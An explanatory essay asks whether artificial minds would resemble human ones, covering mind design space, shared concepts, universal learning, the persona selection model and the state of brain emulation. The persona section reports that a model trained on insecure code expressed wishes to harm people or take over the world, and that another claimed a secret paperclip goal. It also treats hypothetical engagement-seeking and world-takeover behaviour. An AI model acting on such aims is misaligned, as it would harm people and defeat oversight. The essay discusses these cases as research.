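Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, tries to work out how many minds are possible. If the mind is purely physical, a program could in principle simulate any human or animal mind, so Yampolskiy treats every mind as a program. Every program is a string of binary digits, and every such string represents a whole number, so there can be no more possible minds than whole numbers. To show that there are infinitely many, Yampolskiy takes a mind with a favourite number *N*, makes a copy whose favourite number is *N* + 1, and repeats this forever. The roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived are a finite subset of these infinitely many minds.

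Yampolskiy's proof shows that the number of possible minds has little to do with how strange they are. If the first mind in the series is an uploaded human, every later mind is a copy with a larger favourite number, and is just as human, at least until the number becomes too long to remember. Counted this way, there are also infinitely many human-like minds.

### The habit of imagining a person

Yudkowsky and Sotala both add a psychological argument. People evolved among other people, and the most important minds they had to predict were human. The easiest way to predict someone similar to yourself is to imagine being in their place. People often do this without noticing, and it misleads them when the other mind is not similar. Yudkowsky gives the example of old science-fiction magazine covers that show a giant insect-like monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists presumably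 never asked why such a creature would find a woman attractive.

The main experimental evidence comes from a 1996 study by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil of how people think about God. Their subjects said they believed that God could be in several places and attend to many things at once. But when they read stories in which, for instance, God saves people from drowning, their retellings and answers to questions suggested a God who was in one place and did one thing after another. Another group read the same stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors and effectors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. As Yudkowsky reports, this group also described Uncomp in human terms, though significantly less than the first group described God. Sotala adds that the tendency persists even when people are explicitly told to avoid it.

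Because stories present events in order, the study may have encouraged subjects to remember God and Uncomp as acting in order too. But there is other evidence that people model other minds on their own present state. Sotala cites research in which calm people overestimated how much self-control they would have when angry or aroused. If people misjudge even themselves in a different mood, their intuitions about a machine deserve little trust.

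A bias towards seeing human minds everywhere is no evidence that a particular mind isn't human-like. People also see faces in clouds and electrical sockets, but they are still right about the faces of their friends. Barrett and Keil's result removes one common reason for expecting AI to resemble us, the feeling that it obviously would, but gives no reason to expect the opposite.

*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* describes two opposite errors, assuming that an AI must think like a human and assuming that it must behave like a stereotypical machine. People who expect AIs to resent unpaid work make the first error, because nothing guarantees that a machine has the neural circuitry behind human vengefulness. The second error leads people to expect that an AI will carry out instructions blindly, when an AI that is good at predicting the world would know what its operators meant. *The Matrix*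 combines both errors by portraying machines that lack emotions but are disgusted by human emotionality.

As a precaution, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for AGI*, recommend defining intelligence without reference to people, as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. They do so because promises of reward and threats of punishment restrain people but would not restrain a machine so powerful that people could no longer affect whether it reached its goals. This definition keeps human assumptions out of the discussion at the start, though it doesn't show which human traits a particular system will have.

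### From a vast space to a likely mind

An invented mind is not almost certain to be alien just because human minds are a tiny part of the space of possible minds. That conclusion also depends on how likely each design is to be built, which the size of the space does not determine. Builders use particular tools, train on particular data and keep whatever passes their tests, so they do not pick designs at random.

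Suppose that a fraction $f$ of a large but finite stock of designs is human-like, and that builders are $k$ times as likely to arrive at any given human-like design as at any given other one. The probability that they end up with a human-like mind is then

$$P = \frac{kf}{kf + (1 - f)}.$$

Suppose one possible design in a million is human-like. If builders choose at random, $k = 1$ and the chance of a human-like mind is one in a million. If their methods favour human-like designs by a factor of $k = 1{,}000$, the chance is about one in a thousand, and if $k$ is a million, it is about one half. If human traits such as resentment are difficult to build and useless for the task, $k$ is below one and the chance is less than one in a million.

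The minds in Yampolskiy's infinite set can't even all be equally likely. Probabilities have to add up to one, but equal probabilities would add up to infinity if they were above zero, and to zero if they were zero. Any estimate therefore has to favour some minds over others, and the size of the space is no guide to which. Yampolskiy notes in passing that the minds human engineers design occupy only a tiny region of the space. De novo minds in the narrow sense come from that region, or from searches that engineers set up, so where the region is matters much more than what lies outside it.

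Quintin Pope, who studies how people and AI systems form values, makes this objection in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). According to a reader's summary posted with the essay, Pope expects real AI systems to occupy a small part of the space of possible minds, as humans do, much as real data occupy a small part of the space of possible data. For example, almost every possible arrangement of coloured pixels looks like static, but photographs don't, because cameras record a world with objects in it. Pope also observes that people have tried many approaches to AI and that most work poorly. The approach that works best relies on simple learning processes and huge amounts of data, much of it human writing. Both facts narrow the range of likely designs, and the human writing could well make those designs more like us.

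Defenders of the argument from mind design space can reply that it never assumed AI systems would be drawn at random from that space. Its purpose was to stop people from assuming without evidence that AI will have human traits. It still does that if real AI systems occupy only a small region of the space, since human minds may lie outside that region. Yudkowsky and Soares reject both "AI will be like a person" and "AI will be like a mere machine" for the same reason, and say that one has to look at how a system was made and how it behaves. This is a fair reply, but it means that the size of the space cannot by itself show what AI will be like. Their own expectation that a superintelligent AI would most likely be indifferent to humanity therefore has to rest on what training does to AI systems.

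Another reply is that a mind would need many traits at once to fully resemble ours. If a human-like psyche required ten features, and training had an even chance of producing each, only one system in 1,024 would have them all. This argument applies Yudkowsky's gene calculation to minds and, like that calculation, assumes that the features arise independently. They might not, because a system that learned from human letters and novels could pick up several together from writers who had all ten.

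Given this arithmetic, $k$ should probably have a different value for each kind of resemblance. Training on human text plausibly favours human concepts strongly, but it is much less clear that it favours boredom or the fear of death. A mind could also share our concepts but have a combination of abilities that no person has, and so make mistakes that seem strange to us. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence can't be reduced to a single quantity without arbitrary choices, and that even the most capable systems can be expected to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious.

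In the November 2025 essay *The space of minds*, Karpathy compares the pressures that shaped animal minds with those that shape language models. Evolution selected animals for surviving in a dangerous physical world, where failure at almost any task could be fatal, and for dealing with allies and rivals. That produced fear, anger, a drive for status and a fairly even spread of abilities. Developers first train language models to imitate human text, then reward them for solving set problems, and increasingly favour versions that users like. Karpathy expects this to produce a different kind of mind, with uneven abilities and a tendency to flatter, but calls the difference muddled because the models have taken in so much human writing. On this account, imitating text makes the models more like us, while the later rewards may make them less so, and the size of each effect has to be measured.

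How far designers can depart from the human example also depends on how intelligence works, and Sotala concedes several uncertainties about that. Sotala raises them as limits on how easily digital minds could improve themselves, but they also bear on how closely such minds must resemble ours. The human brain does an enormous number of things in parallel, and Sotala infers that general intelligence must involve at least some highly parallel algorithms. If so, designers cannot ignore every feature of the brain. But the brain may work in parallel only to make up for slow neurons, in which case a fast chip could do some of the same work one step at a time.

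The AI researcher Richard Loosemore, whom Sotala cites, raises a deeper doubt. He argues that the behaviour of a whole mind may have no simple connection with the rules its parts follow, in which case nobody could derive general intelligence from mathematical principles. Builders would have to start with an architecture that already works and explore similar ones, and in 2012 the only working architecture was the human one. On this view, an invented mind very different from ours would be possible but very hard to find.

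The last uncertainty is whether intelligence has a compact theory, as gravity does in general relativity, or is a collection of separate tricks. A de novo mind could resemble ours or differ from it in either case. If there is a compact theory, engineers could build a mind without studying the brain. But the brain might embody the same theory, and the two would then share their central principle while differing in motives and materials. If intelligence is a collection of tricks, engineers could assemble a very different collection from ours, but they might find it easier to borrow the one that already works.

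## Arguments that it would resemble ours anyway

Engineers who borrow nothing from the brain might still build something that works like one. Dolphins and sharks have similar shapes because both have to move fast through water. Biologists call this convergence, and AI could likewise converge on the human mind. The same concepts may be useful to any mind that deals with the same world, and limits on computing power may favour the same algorithms. Language models could also resemble us without convergence, because they learn from human writing and may pick up human habits from it.

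### The same world, the same concepts

Sotala, who had written in 2012 that AGI might not resemble the human psyche, later looked for reasons an AI might share human concepts, because this matters for safety. Suppose operators want an AI to stay inside a lead box. They can't write a definition of "inside this box" that covers every case, so the AI has to learn the concept from examples, and it may generalise from them differently than a person would.

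According to the abstract of Sotala's 2015 workshop paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted in *New paper*, the human brain seems to form concepts by a relatively small set of rules, so an AI with similar rules might learn similar concepts. This is a proposal for neuroscience-based design. A companion post, *Concept Safety* (Sotala, 2015), suggests more boldly that there may be one best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task, and that learners with quite different mechanisms might all find it. This argument also applies to de novo AI.

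The main example is word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers. A program that learns to tell valid sentences from invalid ones has to accept "the king sat on his throne" and reject "the king sat on her throne", so it helps to encode gender. In the finished embeddings, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen":

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} \approx \text{queen}.$$

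Other researchers trained programs to place photographs among the words. When they showed one of these programs photographs of cats, which it had never seen in training, it placed them near the word "cat". None of these researchers had tried to imitate the brain.

These programs learned from sentences that people wrote, so they may have absorbed the human way of dividing up the world. Sotala raises this objection and calls it fair. In the discussion below the post, Sotala also says the argument assumes that the same organisation is best for both living cells and digital computers, and that the brain has evolved something close to it. Sotala doubts that the first assumption is literally true and thinks the second depends on the subject matter. People combine sight and touch in a nearly optimal way, but evolution has had little time to prepare them for abstract mathematics.

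The AI safety researcher John Wentworth looks for shared concepts in physics instead of in text. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) starts from the fact that most details of an object make no difference to anything far away. A container of gas has an enormous number of molecules, but an engineer who wants to know how the gas will affect the rest of a machine needs only its temperature, pressure and volume. Collisions between the molecules amplify any small uncertainty about their positions until the only usable information left is conserved quantities such as the total energy. For a gear, the useful summary is its angle of rotation.

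Put simply, let $X$ be the full state of the gas, $Y$ some distant part of the machine, and $S(X)$ a short summary of the gas. The summary is a good abstraction if

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid S(X)),$$

which means that someone who knows the summary can't predict $Y$ any better by learning where each molecule is. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that short summaries of this kind exist for most physical systems, that they are the concepts people use every day, such as "tree" and "car", and that a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same ones.

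A follow-up study tested whether short summaries exist in randomly generated networks of variables. Two distant regions, each with 110 variables, shared only about three to ten dimensions of information. This result doesn't show that such summaries match human concepts, because people have no everyday concepts for the parts of a random network.

In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Sotala objected that concepts depend heavily on people's tasks and tools. Traditional Polynesian navigators sailing between two islands picture a third island and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, even though it was sometimes imaginary. The navigators, in turn, had great difficulty with modern maps. People with the same kind of brain can struggle to grasp each other's concepts of the same ocean, so a machine with different tasks might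 have concepts that are even harder for us to understand.

Wentworth replied that a mind's values influence which abstractions it uses but not which ones are available. An alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would have no concept of a tree, but any alien that had one would have ours, because no natural concept lies arbitrarily close to "tree" without being the same. This reply preserves the hypothesis in a weaker form, in which an AI would share our concepts only where it had reason to attend to the same things. It might also use natural abstractions that people have not yet discovered, just as some ancient cultures had no concept of zero.

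Another participant in the discussion pointed out that some human concepts depend on more than the things they refer to. The concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, but the concept of justice probably depends partly on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. The argument from a shared world therefore supports representational resemblance, most strongly for physical objects.

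An AI's sharing our concepts is little reason to expect it to share our motivations. Wentworth says that if researchers could specify exactly what people mean by a strawberry on a plate, an AI with that goal would really produce one, but it might take over the world in the process. Sotala likewise accepts that an AI could understand what its makers wanted and have no motivation to do it. Shared concepts may still be a precondition for shared values, as Rane, Bruna and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment*, since a machine can't care about well-being without a concept of it.

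### The same limits, the same algorithms

Jacob Cannell, the founder of the computing company Vast.ai, argues that AI and the brain will share learning methods as well as concepts. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) contrasts two theories of the brain. According to the evolved modularity hypothesis, much of the mind's machinery is innate and consists of specialised mechanisms that evolved one by one. According to the universal learning hypothesis, which Cannell defends, evolution supplied a general learning system, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and the brain learns everything else.

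A genome can specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons, but the human genome is too small to specify the human brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Cannell infers that human genes instead specify large modules that grow by repeating a simple pattern. The primary visual cortex contains about 200 million neurons, but the genetic instructions for it need not be longer than those for a much smaller region.

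Experiments on rewired brains provide more direct evidence. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues reported redirecting nerve pathways from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, the region that normally processes sound. The rewired cortex developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex and came to function as visual cortex, though less well than normal. Some blind people who find their way by clicking and listening for echoes process the echoes largely in regions that sighted people use for vision.

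One critic replied that the same specialised regions appear in the same places in nearly everyone, and that people with damage to one of them often never fully recover the lost ability. Cannell answered that much of this pattern could be due to location, because the region closest to the input from the eyes becomes visual, and that other regions can take over after damage but need time to relearn what was lost. His answer explains the consistent layout better than the permanent disabilities. The evidence supports the view that the cortex is much more flexible than a set of fixed modules, though perhaps not fully universal.

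This bears on AI only if engineers arrive at a similar learner. In the discussion of Sotala's post, Cannell argued that any combination of goal, data and computing limits has a single best solution, apart from equivalent ways of encoding it, and that designs become more alike as they approach it. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* gives some support to the idea that good methods are rare. It describes gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their connections in small steps that reduce the error, as perhaps uniquely efficient for searching through huge numbers of parameters. Since Francis Crick's sceptical 1989 article, many scientists have believed that brains can't do the calculations involved, but the textbook cites several proposals for how they might.

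The weak point in Cannell's argument is the claim that designs become more alike as they approach the best one. Two learners can perform almost equally well with very different designs. The best designs for brains and computers may also differ because the two have different limits. Neurons, for example, are slow compared with chips, as Sotala noted earlier.

A famous experiment on vision shows what convergence can look like in practice. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to light and dark patterns, such as edges, at a particular place, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether a program would develop similar detectors if it only had to describe natural images economically. The program represents a small patch of an image, $I(x,y)$, as a sum of basic patterns $\phi_i$,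 each multiplied by an amount $a_i$:

$$I(x,y) \approx \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

It looks for patterns and amounts that make the following cost as small as possible:

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is the error in the reconstructed patch. The second is a penalty for spreading the description over many patterns, with $\lambda$ setting its importance and $\sigma$ a scaling constant. One penalty that Olshausen and Field used was $S(x) = \log(1 + x^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$, a description that uses two patterns in amounts of 1 and 1 has a penalty of $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$. One that uses a single pattern in the amount $\sqrt{2}$ has the same sum of squares but a penalty of only $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. The program therefore favours sparse descriptions, in which most patterns are used little or not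 at all.

Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns of 16 by 16 pixels and trained them on patches from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest. For each patch, the program held the patterns fixed and found the best amount of each to use. It then used the remaining errors, averaged over many patches, to improve the patterns slightly. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the patterns had become short stripes, each confined to a small part of the patch and tuned to one angle and scale. They matched the receptive fields of simple cells closely but not exactly, since they were about 1.3 times as long as they were wide and the receptive fields are about twice as long as they are wide.

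Olshausen and Field's program produced brain-like detectors only with both natural images and a requirement of sparseness, which the researchers chose because they were trying to explain the cortex. They also tried principal components analysis on the photographs, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in brightness. The resulting patterns spread across the whole patch, and most of them did not resemble anything in the cortex. The method detects only relations between pairs of pixels, and an edge involves many pixels at once.

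The experiment is stronger evidence for similar representations at the first stage of vision than for Cannell's claim about algorithms. Cannell himself reports that many different learning algorithms produce cortex-like features from suitable data, so two systems can have similar features without learning in the same way. Olshausen and Field also left much of vision unexplained, including why some simple cells respond only to movement in one direction.

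If Cannell is right about algorithms, AI will resemble the brain in structure as well as in its concepts. Its motives could still differ, because his definition of a universal learner lists initial goals separately from the learning algorithm. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes similarly divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which is a bit like an artificial neural network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals and rewards. Engineers could reproduce the learning subsystem and connect it to rewards that no animal has had. Cannell expects a universal learner that grows up in something like a human body to develop something like a human mind, but it would presumably also need something like human rewards.

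### Learning from human writing

Language models could resemble people for a simpler reason: they learn to predict what people write. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and credit earlier writers with the basic idea. Suppose a story describes Linda asking her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. To predict the next sentence well, a model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. Initial training on huge amounts of text therefore produces a network that can simulate many characters, real and fictional. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

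On this account, training a model to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. This helps explain an otherwise puzzling result from Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure computer code and found that it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. A programmer who secretly inserts security holes is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious person. When the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the model does not turn hostile. Marks and colleagues compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to be a bully.

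Marks and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that controlled this kind of hostility. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, so the hostile behaviour apparently drew on something the model had already learned from text. In *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, Anthropic says it would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

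The theory is harder to reconcile with mistakes that no competent person would make, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the limits of the network, just as a character in a novel may get the boiling point of water wrong because the author doesn't know it. That is plausible, but no behaviour could count against the theory if every human-like act were attributed to the character and every strange one to the network. Evidence from training experiments and from inside the networks is therefore more valuable.

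Yudkowsky and Soares reject the inference that an AI trained to predict people would be like them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* (2025), from If Anyone Builds It, they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. Learning this doesn't make her drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse, perhaps by leading her to confuse one drunk with another. They argue that a language model can't predict people by imagining itself in their place, because it starts with nothing like a human brain to use as a template, so they expect it to find other methods. Even if an AI expressed only noble sentiments, they would regard this as a performance.

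This objection is strong against inferring feelings from words, but weaker against other kinds of resemblance. Being drunk makes it harder to predict what drunks will do, but understanding rivalry and ambition helps to predict what David will do. A good predictor of people probably needs many human concepts even if it has no human feelings. And if a company lets the predicted character send emails and spend money, the character's resentment could matter to everyone else whether or not the network feels any.

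Marks and colleagues partly agree with Yudkowsky and Soares, because they apply human psychology to the Assistant, not to the network that simulates it. The remaining dispute is whether the network has aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other, it is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own.

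Neither extreme fits all the evidence. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued the text as if it came from a computer file. A hidden agent with consistent aims would not be expected to do this. But in another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. It gave an 88% chance to the result that led to the probability problem and 1% to the other. Over many versions of this test, the network without post-training usually gave the two results about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

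The Assistant is also an unusual character, since few people in books have many identical copies or lose their memory after each conversation. Human writing can teach a model how people imagine machines as well as what people are like, and a model that knows it is playing an AI may draw on stories about machines instead. When given a suggestive opening for its answer, Claude Opus 4 claimed a secret goal of making paperclips, a standard example from writing about dangerous AI.

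Later training by reward could weaken the inheritance. If a company rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, for example, the network could learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention. It would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters had that aim. Marks and colleagues think training will usually reuse existing characters because this is easier than building new machinery, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses. Evidence is mixed on how much new ability later training can create. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, while in another, small models seemed to acquire the ability to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

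Companies greatly increased this later training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find that their theory predicted behaviour any worse as a result. They still think it plausible that the theory will become much less useful, particularly if developers train AI on tasks with no human equivalent, such as running hundreds of factories at once. For now, learning from human writing gives good reason to expect human-like concepts and behaviour. It gives reason to expect human-like motives only in the character, and more reward training could weaken even that resemblance.

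### A system with no human data

A system that never learned from people would help separate these arguments. One example would be a robot that teaches itself to live in a forest. It would have cameras and arms, and its builders would reward it for keeping its battery charged, but it would have no access to human text, labels or demonstrations.

If Wentworth is right, the robot will form concepts such as "tree", "stone" and "slope", provided they matter to its task. It will have no obvious use for "justice". A program limited to a board game would share even fewer of our concepts, because it would never encounter the world that most of them describe.

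Cannell's argument implies that the robot will also learn much as the cortex does, and that its mind will differ from ours to the extent that its body, experience and rewards do. To distinguish this from Wentworth's hypothesis, researchers would have to examine how the robot learns, since it might reach the concept of a tree by a method that no brain uses.

The inheritance argument gives no reason to expect any likeness. Marks and colleagues say that programs which learned chess, shogi and Go without human examples must have a "shoggoth-like" kind of agency, because they had no human characters to draw on. But a program can lack a human persona and still share some of our concepts, so their conclusion doesn't rule out convergence. Olshausen and Field's program learned only from photographs of nature, yet it developed detectors like those in the visual cortex. If larger systems trained without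 human data had almost nothing in common with us, human writing would be the best explanation for any likeness language models show.

None of the three arguments gives a reason to expect the robot to feel boredom or envy. It might guard its battery as fiercely as an animal guards its food, but its builders could have chosen a reward that didn't lead to this behavior.

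## The record of whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation aims to produce a mind like ours by copying a brain, so it doesn't depend on convergence or human writing. No one has emulated a human brain. The most complete models so far are of a worm with about 300 neurons and a fly with about 139,000.

### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes a method with three steps. Technicians first preserve a brain chemically, slice it, and scan the slices with a microscope powerful enough to show synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Software then turns the images into a model by tracing every neuron, identifying the types of cell and synapse, and estimating how each one responds to signals. Finally, a computer simulates the model along with a body for it to control and surroundings for it to sense.

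Whole brain emulation works only if the model can leave out the smallest details, an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. The assumption holds for computers, where anyone who knows the bits in memory can predict what a program will do without calculating the currents in the transistors. It fails for turbulent water, because small-scale motion affects the large-scale flow. If brains are like turbulent water in this respect, emulation is infeasible.

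Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain. At level 1, a model consists of large functional modules, as in early AI programs, and at level 11 it tracks quantum interactions between molecules. At a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, they informally polled the invited experts, most of whom thought something between levels 4 and 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Another two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, which track the states and positions of protein complexes. These were guesses, and Zanichelli and colleagues write that it is still an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

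The range of 10^18 to 10^25 operations a second that Sotala took from the roadmap covers levels 4 to 6. For each level, the roadmap also gives two estimates of the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough computing power to run a human brain at normal speed. One assumes that computers improve as fast as supercomputers had been, and the other assumes the slower progress of ordinary computers.

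| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the changing state of each synapse | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each small part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

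The figure for level 5, for example, comes from dividing the brain's neurons into 10^15 compartments and updating each one 10,000 times a second, with 1,000 operations per update:

$$10^{15} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{3} = 10^{22}.$$

The supercomputer dates are too early even on the roadmap's own assumptions. The roadmap starts from Roadrunner, a machine that passed 10^15 operations a second in 2008, and adds 3.7 years for each tenfold improvement. But Roadrunner cost about $100 million. The roadmap's formula for what one dollar buys gives about 2026, 2041 and 2052 instead.

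### What a million dollars buys in 2026

If a Blackwell Ultra, one of NVIDIA's chips for AI and scientific computing, costs $50,000 including its share of a server, a million dollars buys 20 chips. Together they can do roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision scientists commonly use. Level 4 needs 500 times as much, and level 5 five million times as much. The price is a rough assumption, but a somewhat different one would not close these gaps. The roadmap's formula for ordinary computers predicts 2.3 × 10^15 for 2026, so the cautious forecast has turned out to be about right.

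Sandberg and Bostrom were too optimistic about memory. They estimated that level 4 would need 8,000 terabytes and expected a million dollars to buy that much by 2019. A Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so 20 of them have less than 6 terabytes. Ordinary computer memory is cheaper, but a million dollars still buys far less than 8,000 terabytes of it. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing speed does.

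They also estimate that a whole mouse brain made of simple model neurons needs one to two terabytes, so a million dollars would buy enough memory for a mouse. At the same 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. That would take 4,500 to 9,000 chips, which would cost $225 million to $450 million at the assumed price.

A large AI company could afford those chips, but it would have no human brain model to run on them. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

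### From the worm to the mouse

In 1986, John White and colleagues published the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, after a 15-year project in which they traced neurons by hand on printed micrographs. They assembled the map from five different animals. The map did not lead quickly to a working emulation. Contributors to OpenWorm, which began in 2011, have built a simulated worm that crawls, but its nervous system receives no signals back from its body.

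BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does have this feedback. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards attractive chemicals much like a real one. Zhao and colleagues could check only five of the model neurons against electrical recordings from real cells, and they estimated the properties of the others from similar neurons. They also adjusted synapse strengths until the network's activity matched recordings, so the zigzag is partly a result of fitting. The model does not reproduce the worm's ability to learn or sleep.

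The fruit fly has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a connectome of the fly's brain, which contains over 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a model of 127,400 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals while its charge slowly leaks away, and it fires when the total reaches a threshold. The effect of neuron $i$ on neuron $j$ is

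$$w_{ij} = s_i \, n_{ij} \, W,$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $i$ to $j$, and $s_i$ is +1 if neuron $i$ excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. A neuron with 30 synapses onto another therefore pushes it three times as hard as a neuron with 10. The connectome supplies $n_{ij}$, and software predicts $s_i$ by identifying each neuron's transmitter. The only number that Shiu and colleagues had to fit was $W$, the strength of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the brain. They set it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

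The researchers then activated different taste neurons in the model, as well as touch neurons in the antennae, and recorded which other neurons responded. They compared the results with recordings from living flies and with experiments that switched the same neurons on or off. The model was right in 91% of 164 predictions. It also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding.

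Shiu is also a co-author of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so that report's favourable account of this model is not independent. Still, one fitted number could hardly have encoded 164 answers, so most of the model's success must come from the wiring and the predicted transmitters. The tests covered feeding and grooming, two well-studied behaviours with fairly direct routes from sensation to movement. The model has no body, and its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, unlike those of a living fly. It also leaves out gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells, and treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory signals.

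Other researchers have simulated the fly's body. NeuroMechFly has 65 body segments and can walk, groom and, since an update in 2024, follow a scent while avoiding obstacles. In one task it follows another fly using a simulated visual system that Lappalainen and colleagues based on the wiring of real flies. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) simulated a fly that can walk and fly, make rapid turns and steer through winding trenches. Although it is one of the most lifelike simulated flies, its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network, not a copy of a fly's brain. The network learned by trial and error and by imitating recordings of real flies.

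No one has a complete connectome for any mammal. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain, containing roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse was awake. The dataset is rare in showing both structure and function in the same animal, but it is not a running model. People had checked only about 2% of the traced neurons.

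The larger cortical simulations have much less certain wiring. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses in the cortex of a rat, and reproduced some patterns of activity seen in living animals. The project had no connectome, so it placed neurons of realistic shapes in a virtual volume, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the density of synapses seemed realistic. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a brain is realistic only in a statistical sense. Matching the activity of a real brain does not fully answer this objection, because many different combinations of cell and synapse properties can produce the same activity.

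The Allen Institute reports that supercomputers can now run simplified models of the brain on the scale of a whole mammal brain, and other teams have run models approaching the size of a human brain. These simulations test computers more than theories of the brain. A network with as many neurons as a human brain but guessed wiring is much less of an emulation than the fly model.

### From a fly to a human

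In neurons, the step from a fly to a human is

$$\frac{86 \times 10^{9}}{1.39 \times 10^{5}} \approx 620{,}000.$$

The fly's connectome has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm's and took another 38 years. The remaining step, to a human brain, looks even larger when measured by synapses or volume than by neurons. A human brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, two million to 20 million times as many as FlyWire mapped. Its volume is about 30 million times that of a fly's brain, so technicians would have to scan almost 50 times as much tissue for each neuron.

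At FlyWire's rate, checking a human connectome would take about 20 million person-years. Checking by hand would probably take longer, since mammalian neurons are harder to trace. But software is improving quickly, and in 2025 Januszewski and colleagues reported an AI system that makes checking 84 times as fast on good images. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total to $86 billion.

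Uncompressed images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, while all the world's digital storage in 2025 was an estimated 16 zettabytes. The best compression methods would reduce the size of the images more than a hundredfold. Mapping a human brain would therefore be very expensive, but it doesn't seem to require new science.

Recording what every neuron does is harder. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can observe single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. The best recordings in mice cover about one million of the brain's 70 million neurons. In people, surgeons have used fine electrodes to record up to about 100 neurons at a time from a single insertion. Even in the worm and the young zebrafish, no one has recorded 90% of the neurons at once. To emulate a human brain, researchers would therefore have to work out what nearly all its neurons do from how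 they look after death.

### Does a wiring map determine function?

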